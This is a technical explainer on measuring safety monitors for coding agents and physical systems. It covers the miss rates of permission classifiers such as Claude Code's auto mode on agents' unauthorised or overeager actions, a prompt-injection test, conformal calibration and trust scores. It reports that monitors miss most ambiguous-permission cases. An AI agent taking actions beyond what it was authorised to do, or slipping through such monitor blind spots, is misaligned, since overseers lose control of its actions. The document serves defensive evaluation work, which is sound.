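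But *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Codex on a benchmark of ambiguous requests, and Codex's reviewer stopped only 6 of 84 unauthorised actions. At that catch rate, seven correct denials would imply about 98 unsafe actions in total. Only an audit of the "safe" verdicts can show which estimate is more accurate.

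### How errors add up over many checks

An agent's work session may involve hundreds of checks, and a small error rate per check can become a large one per session. If false alarms are independent and each check of a safe action has probability $f$ of producing one, the chance of at least one in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f=0.004$ and $n=200$, the probability of at least one wrong block is 55%. A user who hears that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions might not expect a wrong block in more than half of sessions that long.

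Actual sessions can differ considerably from this calculation. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a denial, correct or false. The formula reaches 10% after only 26 checks. Gusto's sessions may be shorter than 200 checks, and many tool calls, such as reading a file, never go to the classifier. False alarms probably also cluster, since an agent that retries a blocked command is likely to set off the same false alarm. Clustering keeps the average at 0.8 false alarms per 200 checks but concentrates them in fewer sessions.

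Misses also accumulate over many actions. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe and the classifier misses 17% of unsafe actions, a 200-action session has about a 3% chance of containing at least one miss. A company that runs 1,000 such sessions a day should expect about 34 misses daily.

### How much a small test can show

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 actions. Another 52 actions of the same kind might easily have produced six or thirteen misses, so the true rate could be well above or below 17%.

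The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, makes this precise. Its lower end $m_L$ is the miss rate at which nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end $m_U$ is the rate at which nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If $X$ is the number of misses among 52 independent cases,

$$P(X\ge 9\mid m_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 9\mid m_U)=0.025.$$

Solving these gives an interval from 8.2% to 30.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

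Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, $\hat m\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)/n}$, where $\hat m$ is the measured rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula fails on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When a monitor makes no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved the monitor perfect. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. For auto mode, the Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%. For a miss rate, an interval that is too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

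The uncertainty affects "safe" verdicts much more than "unsafe" ones. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the interval puts the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong between one in 12,100 and one in 3,300. Across the same interval, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right falls only from 19% to 15%, because it depends mainly on the base rate and the false alarm rate.

No interval accounts for how the cases were chosen. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes unsafe actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. The developers also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, for example when deciding which parts of the session the classifier should read. A classifier tends to do somewhat better on cases that guided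 its design than on new ones.

If a test finds no misses at all, there is a convenient shortcut. The chance of no misses in $n$ independent unsafe cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. If auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 6%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial didn't observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for those effects. The same question applies to whoever labeled the cases in a monitor's test.

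By the same rule, a developer needs about 300 unsafe cases with no misses to show that the miss rate is below 1%. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting that many from ordinary use means searching about 300,000 actions. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would mean searching about three million.

Measuring false alarms takes much less work. Nearly all ordinary actions are safe, so a developer can run the monitor on 10,000 of them and examine only the few it blocks. If auto mode wrongly blocked 40 of its 10,000 calls, the exact interval around 0.4% runs only from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

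Developers therefore often create synthetic unsafe cases. Trębacz and colleagues did so because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send confidential data to outsiders, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them. The confidence interval is narrow, about 4% to 7%, but the test covered only synthetic attempts at one kind of harm, so it doesn't make the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions any more certain.

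Repeating a test can also make a sample look larger than it is. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude Code in auto mode. The attacks planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models. For 720 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But if the ten attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4%.

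The result is also weak evidence about the monitor, because the models themselves already resisted nearly all of these attacks. With auto mode switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

Some monitors give different verdicts when they judge the same case again. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer comparing two versions of the classifier on those actions could see a difference of six misses from this variation alone.

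### The same monitor on a different population

A monitor's miss rate depends on the cases it is tested on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can vary. The paper introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date branches of code. The requests deliberately leave some doubt about which items the agent may touch. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%.

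The result looks even worse under Bayes' rule, which shows that auto mode's verdicts gave an operator essentially no information about whether an action was unsafe. Before any verdict, 56% of the actions were unsafe. Of the 49 that auto mode blocked, 55% were unsafe, and of the 204 it allowed, 56% were.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%, since the benchmark is a stress test and the 17% comes from real work. The 64-point gap still needs explaining, because operators have to decide whether their own use is closer to the stress test or to that real work.

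Part of the 64-point gap arises because the classifier did not examine every action. Auto mode allows some categories of action without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions fell into one of them. Of these 93, 51 were unsafe, and all 51 count as misses. On the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The unexamined actions therefore account for about 11 points of the gap. An operator should use the overall miss rate of 81%, which describes the protection they get, while someone trying to improve the classifier needs the 70%.

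The kind of case matters more. Anthropic examined the real overeager actions that auto mode missed and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger correctly, but had treated something the user said as permission when it didn't cover the action. AmPermBench consists almost entirely of questions about permission, with authorised and unauthorised items side by side.

If a population contains several types of unsafe case, and type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of them and has miss rate $m_k$, the overall miss rate is

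$$m=\sum_k w_k m_k.$$

Suppose auto mode misses 5.7% of attempts to leak data and 70.3% of ambiguous permission cases. If 82% of cases were of the first type and 18% of the second, the overall miss rate would be 17%. The real mix is surely more complicated, but the example shows that a monitor with an average miss rate of 17% can still miss most cases of one type. Anyone whose work consists mainly of that type should expect a miss rate closer to 70%.

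False alarms depend on the population in the same way. Most everyday tool calls are plainly harmless, whereas the authorised actions in AmPermBench closely resemble the unauthorised ones. Abbasi and colleagues held the base rate at 2% and varied only the share of safe sessions that were hard to distinguish from unsafe ones. Their detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

The labels explain much of the rest. Ji and colleagues had a language model compare each action with a fixed list of permitted items, which they describe as a mechanical application of the limits stated in each request. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Reversing the six disputed labels would only lower the miss rate to 79.6%, so careless labelling isn't the problem.

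When Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on the benchmark, however, 132 of the 143 actions labelled unauthorised in the answer key broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. One such rule is that the agent may delete only the user's own files. A classifier can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given, although it could treat the lack of a stated rule as a reason to block.

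They then added the missing rules to the requests and ran the classifiers on the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. This suggests that most of the original errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. Real users would have to write the rules themselves, and would probably leave some out.

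The published figures for Claude Code's auto mode therefore span almost the whole range:

| Test cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions and everyday tool calls, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| AmPermBench, all actions, April 2026 | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier examined | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
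| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| AmPermBench, newer version, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The same actions with the rules stated | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

The classifier also changed over these months, so the table mixes differences between populations with differences between versions. The drop from 70% to 54% may be due to chance, since the exact confidence interval for 13 misses out of 24 is 33% to 74%.

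Error rates are also hard to compare between products. In the November tests, Codex's classifier missed 93% of the 84 unauthorised actions its agent proposed, and Claude Code's missed 54% of 24. Each classifier judged only its own agent's actions, and one set may have been harder to judge than the other.

A low miss rate can also be an artefact of how a system handles refusals. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The stronger model had refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

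### Comparison with human approval

Auto mode's error rates also need to be compared with those of the person whose approval it replaces. Anthropic found that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could mean either that nearly all the actions are fine or that people have stopped reading the prompts.

To find out which, the company paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

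Because both judged the same commands, the results pair up:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding an inattentive person behind the classifier would have helped very little. Testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that auto mode allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to spot.

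This result has several limitations. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a developer protecting a real database might do better. The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike most AmPermBench cases, where the danger depends on who owns a file. The study planted only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for either side. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for sampling error to explain, and it is consistent with the high approval rate in ordinary use.

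Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, and the flagging may have worked differently for the two groups.

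Bayes' rule applies to a person's approval just as it does to a classifier's. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for an unsafe action, and people approve 86.4% of the unsafe actions and 97% of all actions. An approved action then has about a one in 1,100 chance of being unsafe, only slightly lower than the one in 1,000 chance before review. If auto mode misses 11% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of safe ones, an action it allows has about a one in 9,000 chance of being unsafe. Someone who reads every command carefully could do better than either, and in March Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a user.

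## Put a statistical bound on missed unsafe states

A test measures a monitor's miss rate at a threshold that has already been chosen. With conformal prediction, the developer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate, and the method uses known unsafe cases to find a threshold that keeps misses at or below that rate on average. It needs no assumptions about how good the classifier is, and a few dozen unsafe cases can be enough. However, the guarantee averages over things that an operator may care about separately.

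### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose a developer has $N$ unsafe cases and scores each one by how little it resembles known dangers, so that a low score means danger, the reverse of the earlier scores. A new unsafe case arrives with score $s_{N+1}$. The $N+1$ scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true when all the cases are independent draws from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $N+1$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the method depends on this fact about ranks.

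Let $s_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of the $N$ calibration scores. The new score is at or below $s_{(k)}$ if it ranks among the lowest $k$ of all $N+1$ scores. If no two scores are equal,

$$\Pr\left(s_{N+1}\le s_{(k)}\right)=\frac{k}{N+1},$$

and ties can only raise this probability. The monitor alerts whenever a score is at or below $s_{(k)}$. To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of unsafe cases, it needs $k/(N+1)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, and the smallest rank that achieves this is

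$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 unsafe cases and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so $k=46$ and the average miss rate is 5/51, or 9.8%. Without the "+1", which matters in samples this small, the developer would use the 45th score and the average miss rate would be 6/51, or 11.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves out the correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

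The rank can't exceed $N$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$. With 50 unsafe cases, the bound can't go below about 2%, and a bound of 0.1% needs 999 cases. Even 999 is a small number by the standards of most testing. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether 30 dangerous situations could guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. By this formula they can, since 1/31 is about 3.2%.

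The bound holds however poor the score is, and a better score only reduces false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the monitor would alert on about 90% of safe cases too. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found this with a simulated drone that steers through a gate using its camera. They tried four ways of compressing the images before scoring them. The average miss rate stayed within the bound for all four, while the false alarm rates differed.

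The number of false alarms varies widely. Luo and colleagues report false alarm rates below 1% in many of their set-ups, which included a driver warning system and a robot that picks up objects. But *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which compares several kinds of monitor on benchmark systems, found that the conformal monitors were far less accurate than the others.

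### A monitor for test flights

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly know. The monitor must warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft breaks a limit, so that the pilot can abort in time.

In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands the rudder one way and then the other, for one second each. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. The researchers model the aircraft with matrices that relate its motion to the rudder and ailerons. They draw new values for these matrices for every flight, within a range that represents engineers' uncertainty about them. They simulate flights until they have 50 unsafe ones, and they also keep the safe ones that occur along the way.

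At each moment the monitor takes the last three readings, which are 0.05 seconds apart. A reading consists of six numbers: the sideslip angle, the roll and yaw rates, the sideways acceleration, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder. A linear formula, fitted to the safe flights, uses these 18 numbers to predict the reading 0.25 seconds later. The monitor then compares the prediction $y$ with two sets of stored examples:

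$$s(y)=\min_{u\in U}\lVert y-u\rVert^2-\min_{v\in V}\lVert y-v\rVert^2.$$

$U$ holds one prediction from each unsafe flight, made 0.25 seconds before the violation, and $V$ holds predictions from safe flights. The score is negative if $y$ is closer to an unsafe example than to any safe one.

To calibrate the monitor, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe examples against the other 49 and the safe ones. For a 10% bound, they set the threshold at the 46th smallest score.

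This uses the same 50 examples for classifying and calibrating. The simpler method, split conformal prediction, fixes the score on one set of cases and calibrates on another, which leaves too little data for each if unsafe cases are scarce. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both purposes, but strictly it requires adding each new case to the set and recalculating all the old scores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour monitor can skip this step. Adding the new case could only bring some old example's nearest neighbour closer and lower its score, so leaving it out keeps the threshold at least as high and the monitor alerts at least as often. They also showed that the bound isn't very loose. For a score like this one, with 50 examples and no ties, the average miss rate is between about 6% and 10%.

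The pilot sees a conformal p-value rather than the raw score. If $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ are the calibration scores, it is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge s(y)\}}{N+1},$$

where # counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one. The monitor alerts when $p$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A value of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of danger. It means that about half of the known unsafe examples looked no more dangerous than the present state. In one safe flight that the paper plots, the p-value stayed at its minimum, which is 1/51. In an unsafe flight it rose and peaked around 0.25 seconds before the violation.

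For the main test, the researchers built the monitor from ten separate training sets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tried it on 500 new simulated flights. They compared it with four alternatives. One scored the 18 recent numbers without predicting anything. Another used principal component analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce the 18 numbers to six. The other two scored only the sideways acceleration, one using its current value and the other its predicted value.

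All five monitors used conformal calibration, so the bound applied to each, and the main comparison was how often they raised false alarms. The main monitor's average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. It also left more safe flights undisturbed than three of the alternatives, but not more than the fourth, which was based on predicted sideways acceleration. The fourth has an advantage because its score uses the safety rule directly. Where a developer can write the rule down and evaluate it quickly, a score built from the rule seems the better choice, and the nearest-neighbour score is for cases where they can't. The good result for predicted acceleration also suggests that much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

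Feldman, Harp and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and it covers one manoeuvre in a linear simulation. A quarter of a second is roughly how long people take just to react to a signal, so a real pilot would probably need an earlier warning. That would require predicting further ahead, which would presumably be less accurate and bring more false alarms.

### Calibrating on unsafe cases alone

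All 50 calibration flights were unsafe. If developers calibrate on a mix of safe and unsafe cases instead, the guarantee can be valid even if the monitor misses every unsafe case.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone, shows how. It limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. Given $n$ calibration actions, it chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

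$$\frac{\text{harmful actions let through}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and 10 of 10,000 calibration actions are harmful. Letting all ten through gives 11/10,001, or about 0.1%, well within the limit. The method would therefore block nothing and miss 100% of harmful actions. The limit on total harm would still hold, and for some purposes that is what an operator wants, but it would not measure how well the monitor detects danger.

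Label-conditional calibration computes a threshold using only cases with a given label. When that label is "unsafe", the method bounds the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses, however rare those cases are. Luo and colleagues calibrate their driver warnings this way, and Kim and colleagues set the threshold for their pouring robot from trajectories that ended in a spill. The bound still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the kinds of unsafe cases stay the same. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) derives a guarantee of this kind for attacks on agents that call outside tools.

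The disadvantage is that only unsafe cases count towards the sample size. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that if a class has fewer than $1/\varepsilon-1$ cases, its threshold becomes infinite. A monitor with too few unsafe cases would therefore flag everything.

The same dilution can happen within the unsafe class. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* points out that the average risk over all the fields of a tool call can be acceptable while the few that matter most, such as a password or the recipient of a payment, exceed their limit. It therefore calibrates each type of field separately, but each type then needs enough cases of its own. If 50 unsafe cases fall evenly into five types, there are ten of each, and the lowest possible bound for any type is 1/11, or 9%. For problems with many classes, *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise. It guarantees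 the average of the classes' success rates, giving rare classes as much weight as common ones. One class could still have a low success rate if others made up for it.

A developer can also calibrate on the safe label, which bounds false alarms. Each case then has two p-values, one for each label, and the developer can use them to compute the confidence and credibility measures that help identify doubtful verdicts.

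### Monitors that bound false alarms instead

Several recent conformal monitors calibrate only on safe cases, because failures are rare and may take forms that nobody has seen. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, sets its threshold from the highest score in each successful run. *SAFE* (2025) uses a conformal threshold that varies during a task to predict failures of robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

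*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on successes to bound false alarms, because a system that raises them often is impractical. It warns that this method does not guarantee detecting failures. Anyone who reads that a monitor has a "conformal guarantee" should therefore check which error the guarantee covers.

The unbounded error can become very large. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate classifiers for phishing and spam, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. They compared this with choosing a threshold on ordinary validation data:

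| Classifier | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 43.6% |

The conformal thresholds met the target, unlike the ordinary ones. But GPT-4o now missed more than four in ten malicious or unwanted emails, which Bista and colleagues consider too many for practical use.

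Much of the trouble came from coarse scores. The researchers asked these older models to state a probability, and GPT-4o gave only ten different values. A threshold can only fall between two of those values, so when one threshold gave slightly too many false alarms, the researchers had to move to a much stricter one. In a separate test, they let GPT-4o's answers vary randomly and averaged three of them, which produced 105 distinct scores instead of 33. Misses fell from 71.5% to 26.8%, while the false alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. If a monitor bounds misses instead, coarse scores force it to raise extra false alarms.

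### The bound is an average over calibration sets

The 10% bound applies to the average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, not to the threshold from any one set. Developers normally calibrate once and then use that threshold for a long time, so an unlucky set can leave them with a considerably worse monitor.

For the split version, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact spread. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no scores are tied, the true miss rate $M$ of the finished monitor follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions:

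$$M\sim\text{Beta}(N+1-k,\;k).$$

For a target of 10%, this gives:

| Unsafe calibration cases | Lowest possible bound | True miss rate in 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 3% to 19% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 6% to 14% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 8% to 12% |

With 50 cases, 43% of calibration sets produce a monitor that misses more than 10% of unsafe cases. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure about their own monitor can use a stricter threshold. Setting it at the 49th score instead of the 46th reduces the chance of missing more than 10% of unsafe cases to about 3%, but causes more false alarms.

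Conformal prediction seems to need much less data than the rule of three because its guarantee is weaker. It can give a 1% bound with 99 unsafe cases instead of about 300. But if a developer sets the threshold at the highest of 99 scores, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%. By the same calculation, that chance is 5% with 300 cases.

In the flight study, the monitor that scored predicted sideways acceleration slightly exceeded its bound. Feldman, Harp and colleagues attribute this to averaging over a limited number of trials, which is plausible given the spread. At a 10% target, a single monitor's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so the average of ten would still have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

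No general result like this exists for full conformal prediction, which the nearest-neighbour monitor uses. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which nearly one training set in ten produces a predictor that is always wrong. The score still satisfies a 10% bound on average, because the other training sets produce predictors that are almost never wrong. Ordinary scores are unlikely to behave so badly. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues rebuilt a nearest-neighbour monitor 1,000 times, using 30 unsafe examples each time, and its true miss rate generally stayed close to the target.

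### The base rate still decides what "safe" is worth

To work out how often "safe" verdicts are wrong using Bayes' rule, an operator needs the base rate of unsafe states and the false alarm rate as well as a bound on the miss rate. Calibrating on unsafe cases provides only the bound on the miss rate.

In one of the drone simulations by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, the controller didn't know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of flights. A monitor that misses 10% of those crashes would fail to warn of a crash in 5.2% of all flights. If it never raises a false alarm, about 10% of the flights without an alert end in a crash. If it raises a false alarm in half of the safe flights, that share rises to 18%, because fewer of the flights without an alert are safe ones. If only one flight in 1,000 crashed, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give shares of about one in 10,000 and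 one in 5,000.

A developer can choose $\varepsilon$ from the base rate. If a share $\beta$ of runs become unsafe and the developer wants at most a share $\eta$ of all runs to fail without warning, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon\le\eta/\beta$. For the drone that crashes in 52% of flights, limiting unwarned crashes to 1% of flights requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 1.9%, which takes at least 51 unsafe examples.

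### Whole runs as the unit

Successive moments of one flight resemble each other, so they aren't exchangeable with moments from other flights. If a developer took 20 consecutive moments from each of 50 unsafe flights, they would have only 50 flights to base a bound on, too few for the 0.1% bound that the 1,000 rows of data appear to support.

The flight monitor avoids this by taking one example from each unsafe flight. It checks every moment at run time, but the guarantee depends only on the check 0.25 seconds before the violation. The probability of no alert at that moment is at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability of no alert at any time up to then is also at most $\varepsilon$. The bound therefore covers the whole flight without assuming that its moments are independent.

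Other designs calibrate on the worst moment in each run. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for a controller that has to estimate its own state, using the largest estimation error in each run. Another approach, which needs more calibration data, is to bound the risk at every step and add up the bounds. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) does this for agents that call tools. If the chance of an unsafe run over $H$ steps must stay below $\delta$, each step may contribute at most $\delta/H$. For 200 steps and a 5% limit, that is 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration cases.

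The bound can still hold approximately when the calibration steps are dependent. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) proves that the loss is small if the sequence of scores is close to exchangeable, in a sense the paper defines. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, show that dependence also changes how far the actual error rate differs from the target. Both results help a developer who knows how strong the dependence is, but this may be hard to establish for a new system.

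Whole runs can also be related to each other. Luo and colleagues contrast a single driver with a company that runs a large fleet. Most drivers will never experience more than one dangerous situation that needs a warning, so a low chance of missing it is all they need. The company has to worry that one miss makes others more likely, because the bound does not rule out many cars failing together. In two real driving datasets, Luo and colleagues found that the misses were not highly correlated.

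### The simulator's flights and real flights

The bound requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the cases the monitor is used on. In the flight study, this means treating the real aircraft as one more random draw from the simulator. If the aircraft's parameters lie outside the simulated range, or if it behaves in ways that a linear model can't represent, the 10% bound doesn't apply.

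Even within a simulator, someone has to choose which states to sample. Cairoli and colleagues note that the sample could be spread uniformly over all states or drawn from the states the system tends to visit. A monitor calibrated on the uniform sample may have a higher miss rate in use than in calibration if the real system spends much of its time near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

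If the unsafe cases in use are distributed differently from those in calibration, the bound on the average miss rate rises from $\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon+d$. Here $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A distance of 0.05 would raise a 10% bound to at most 15%. Bista and colleagues state the equivalent result for false alarms. Nobody can calculate $d$ for a real aircraft without data on how it fails, and methods that reweight the calibration cases after a shift need similar information.

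Leaving a whole kind of failure out of the calibration data seems to be worse than including the different kinds in the wrong proportions. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues simulated a drone in a room with obstacles on both sides and varied how often it started on each side. They set a target miss rate of 5%. The actual rate stayed near 5% as long as the calibration data included crashes on both sides, even when the data came from a 25:75 mixture of starting positions. When the data contained no crashes from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from that side became more common.

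The same applies to monitors for language models. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data would be enough for a bound of 0.1%, but only for leaks generated in the same way, and an attacker looks for leaks unlike those. *What Can Be Enforced?* calculates that if an attacker can raise the risk at each step by $\bar\eta$, the bound for a run of $H$ steps rises by up to $H\bar\eta$. Over 200 steps, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk per step could add 20 percentage points to the bound.

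## Pick out the individual verdicts that should not be relied on

A bound on the average miss rate doesn't show which verdicts are doubtful. An operator who could identify them would decline to act on them, which researchers call rejection, and would act only on the rest. The operator has to identify them without knowing the right answers, so every method uses some number that tends to differ between right and wrong verdicts.

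### Why a network's own confidence can mislead

The most convenient number for deciding which verdicts to rely on is the network's own output probability. If the network gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 for one state and 0.6 for another, the obvious policy is to accept the first verdict and reject the second.

Rejecting verdicts whose output falls below a cut-off fails when the network gives wrong verdicts high outputs. Recalibrating the outputs usually doesn't help because, as Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, it typically leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, at least when there are two labels. Suppose a wrong verdict has an output of 0.99 and a right one has 0.95. Recalibration might lower these to 0.9 and 0.8, but any cut-off that rejects the wrong verdict will still reject the right one.

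Bortolussi and colleagues had the same problem with monitors for physical systems. In their earlier experiments, they measured uncertainty by the difference between the network's probabilities for the two labels. This measure detected errors poorly because the network was overconfident in its wrong verdicts.

### The trust score

Jiang and colleagues' alternative checks whether the verdict fits the labelled examples nearby. It needs only the verdict and a set of labelled cases, not the network's output scores, so it works with any classifier.

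The method begins by removing outliers. For each labelled example, it finds the distance to the tenth-nearest example with the same label, and it discards a chosen share of the examples for which this distance is largest. Let $\hat H_{\text{same}}$ be the remaining examples whose label matches the verdict on a new case $x$, and $\hat H_{\text{other}}$ the remaining examples of the nearest other label. If $d$ is the distance to the closest example in a set, the trust score is

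$$\xi(x)=\frac{d(x,\hat H_{\text{other}})}{d(x,\hat H_{\text{same}})}.$$

Suppose a state lies 0.2 from the nearest "safe" example and 0.6 from the nearest "unsafe" one. A "safe" verdict gets a trust score of 3, while an "unsafe" verdict would get 1/3. The flight-test monitor described earlier compares the same two distances to reach its verdict, whereas the trust score uses them to check another classifier's verdict.

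Jiang and colleagues prove that a verdict with a high enough trust score agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label given the input, and that a verdict with a low enough score disagrees with it. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores near 1. It assumes a large sample and classes separated well enough that a case clearly closer to one class's dense region is more likely to belong to that class.

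A verdict can agree with the optimal classifier and still be wrong. If a monitor sees only a single photograph of a car, which doesn't show the car's speed, even the best possible verdict will often be wrong, and its trust score may still be high. The theorem therefore identifies verdicts that are unreasonable given the input, but not every mistaken verdict.

In experiments with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small standard datasets, the trust score identified both right and wrong verdicts more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier improved. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, even when Jiang and colleagues measured distances between the network's internal representations instead of the raw images. They describe the result on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes,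 as essentially negative.

The score therefore looks most useful for monitors whose input is a few physical variables, such as an angle and a speed. But such monitors are often more than 99% accurate already, and the score's advantage over plain confidence was smallest for monitors that accurate.

### Neural predictive monitoring

In 2019, Bortolussi and colleagues introduced neural predictive monitoring, which combines a safety monitor with a complete procedure for rejecting unreliable verdicts. Their 2021 paper adds Bayesian versions and a larger comparison.

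The procedure starts with a state classifier, a small network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For most systems, the researchers labelled 20,000 states with an oracle, trained the network on about 70% of them and kept the rest for calibration. For the much larger helicopter model, they labelled 100,000 states.

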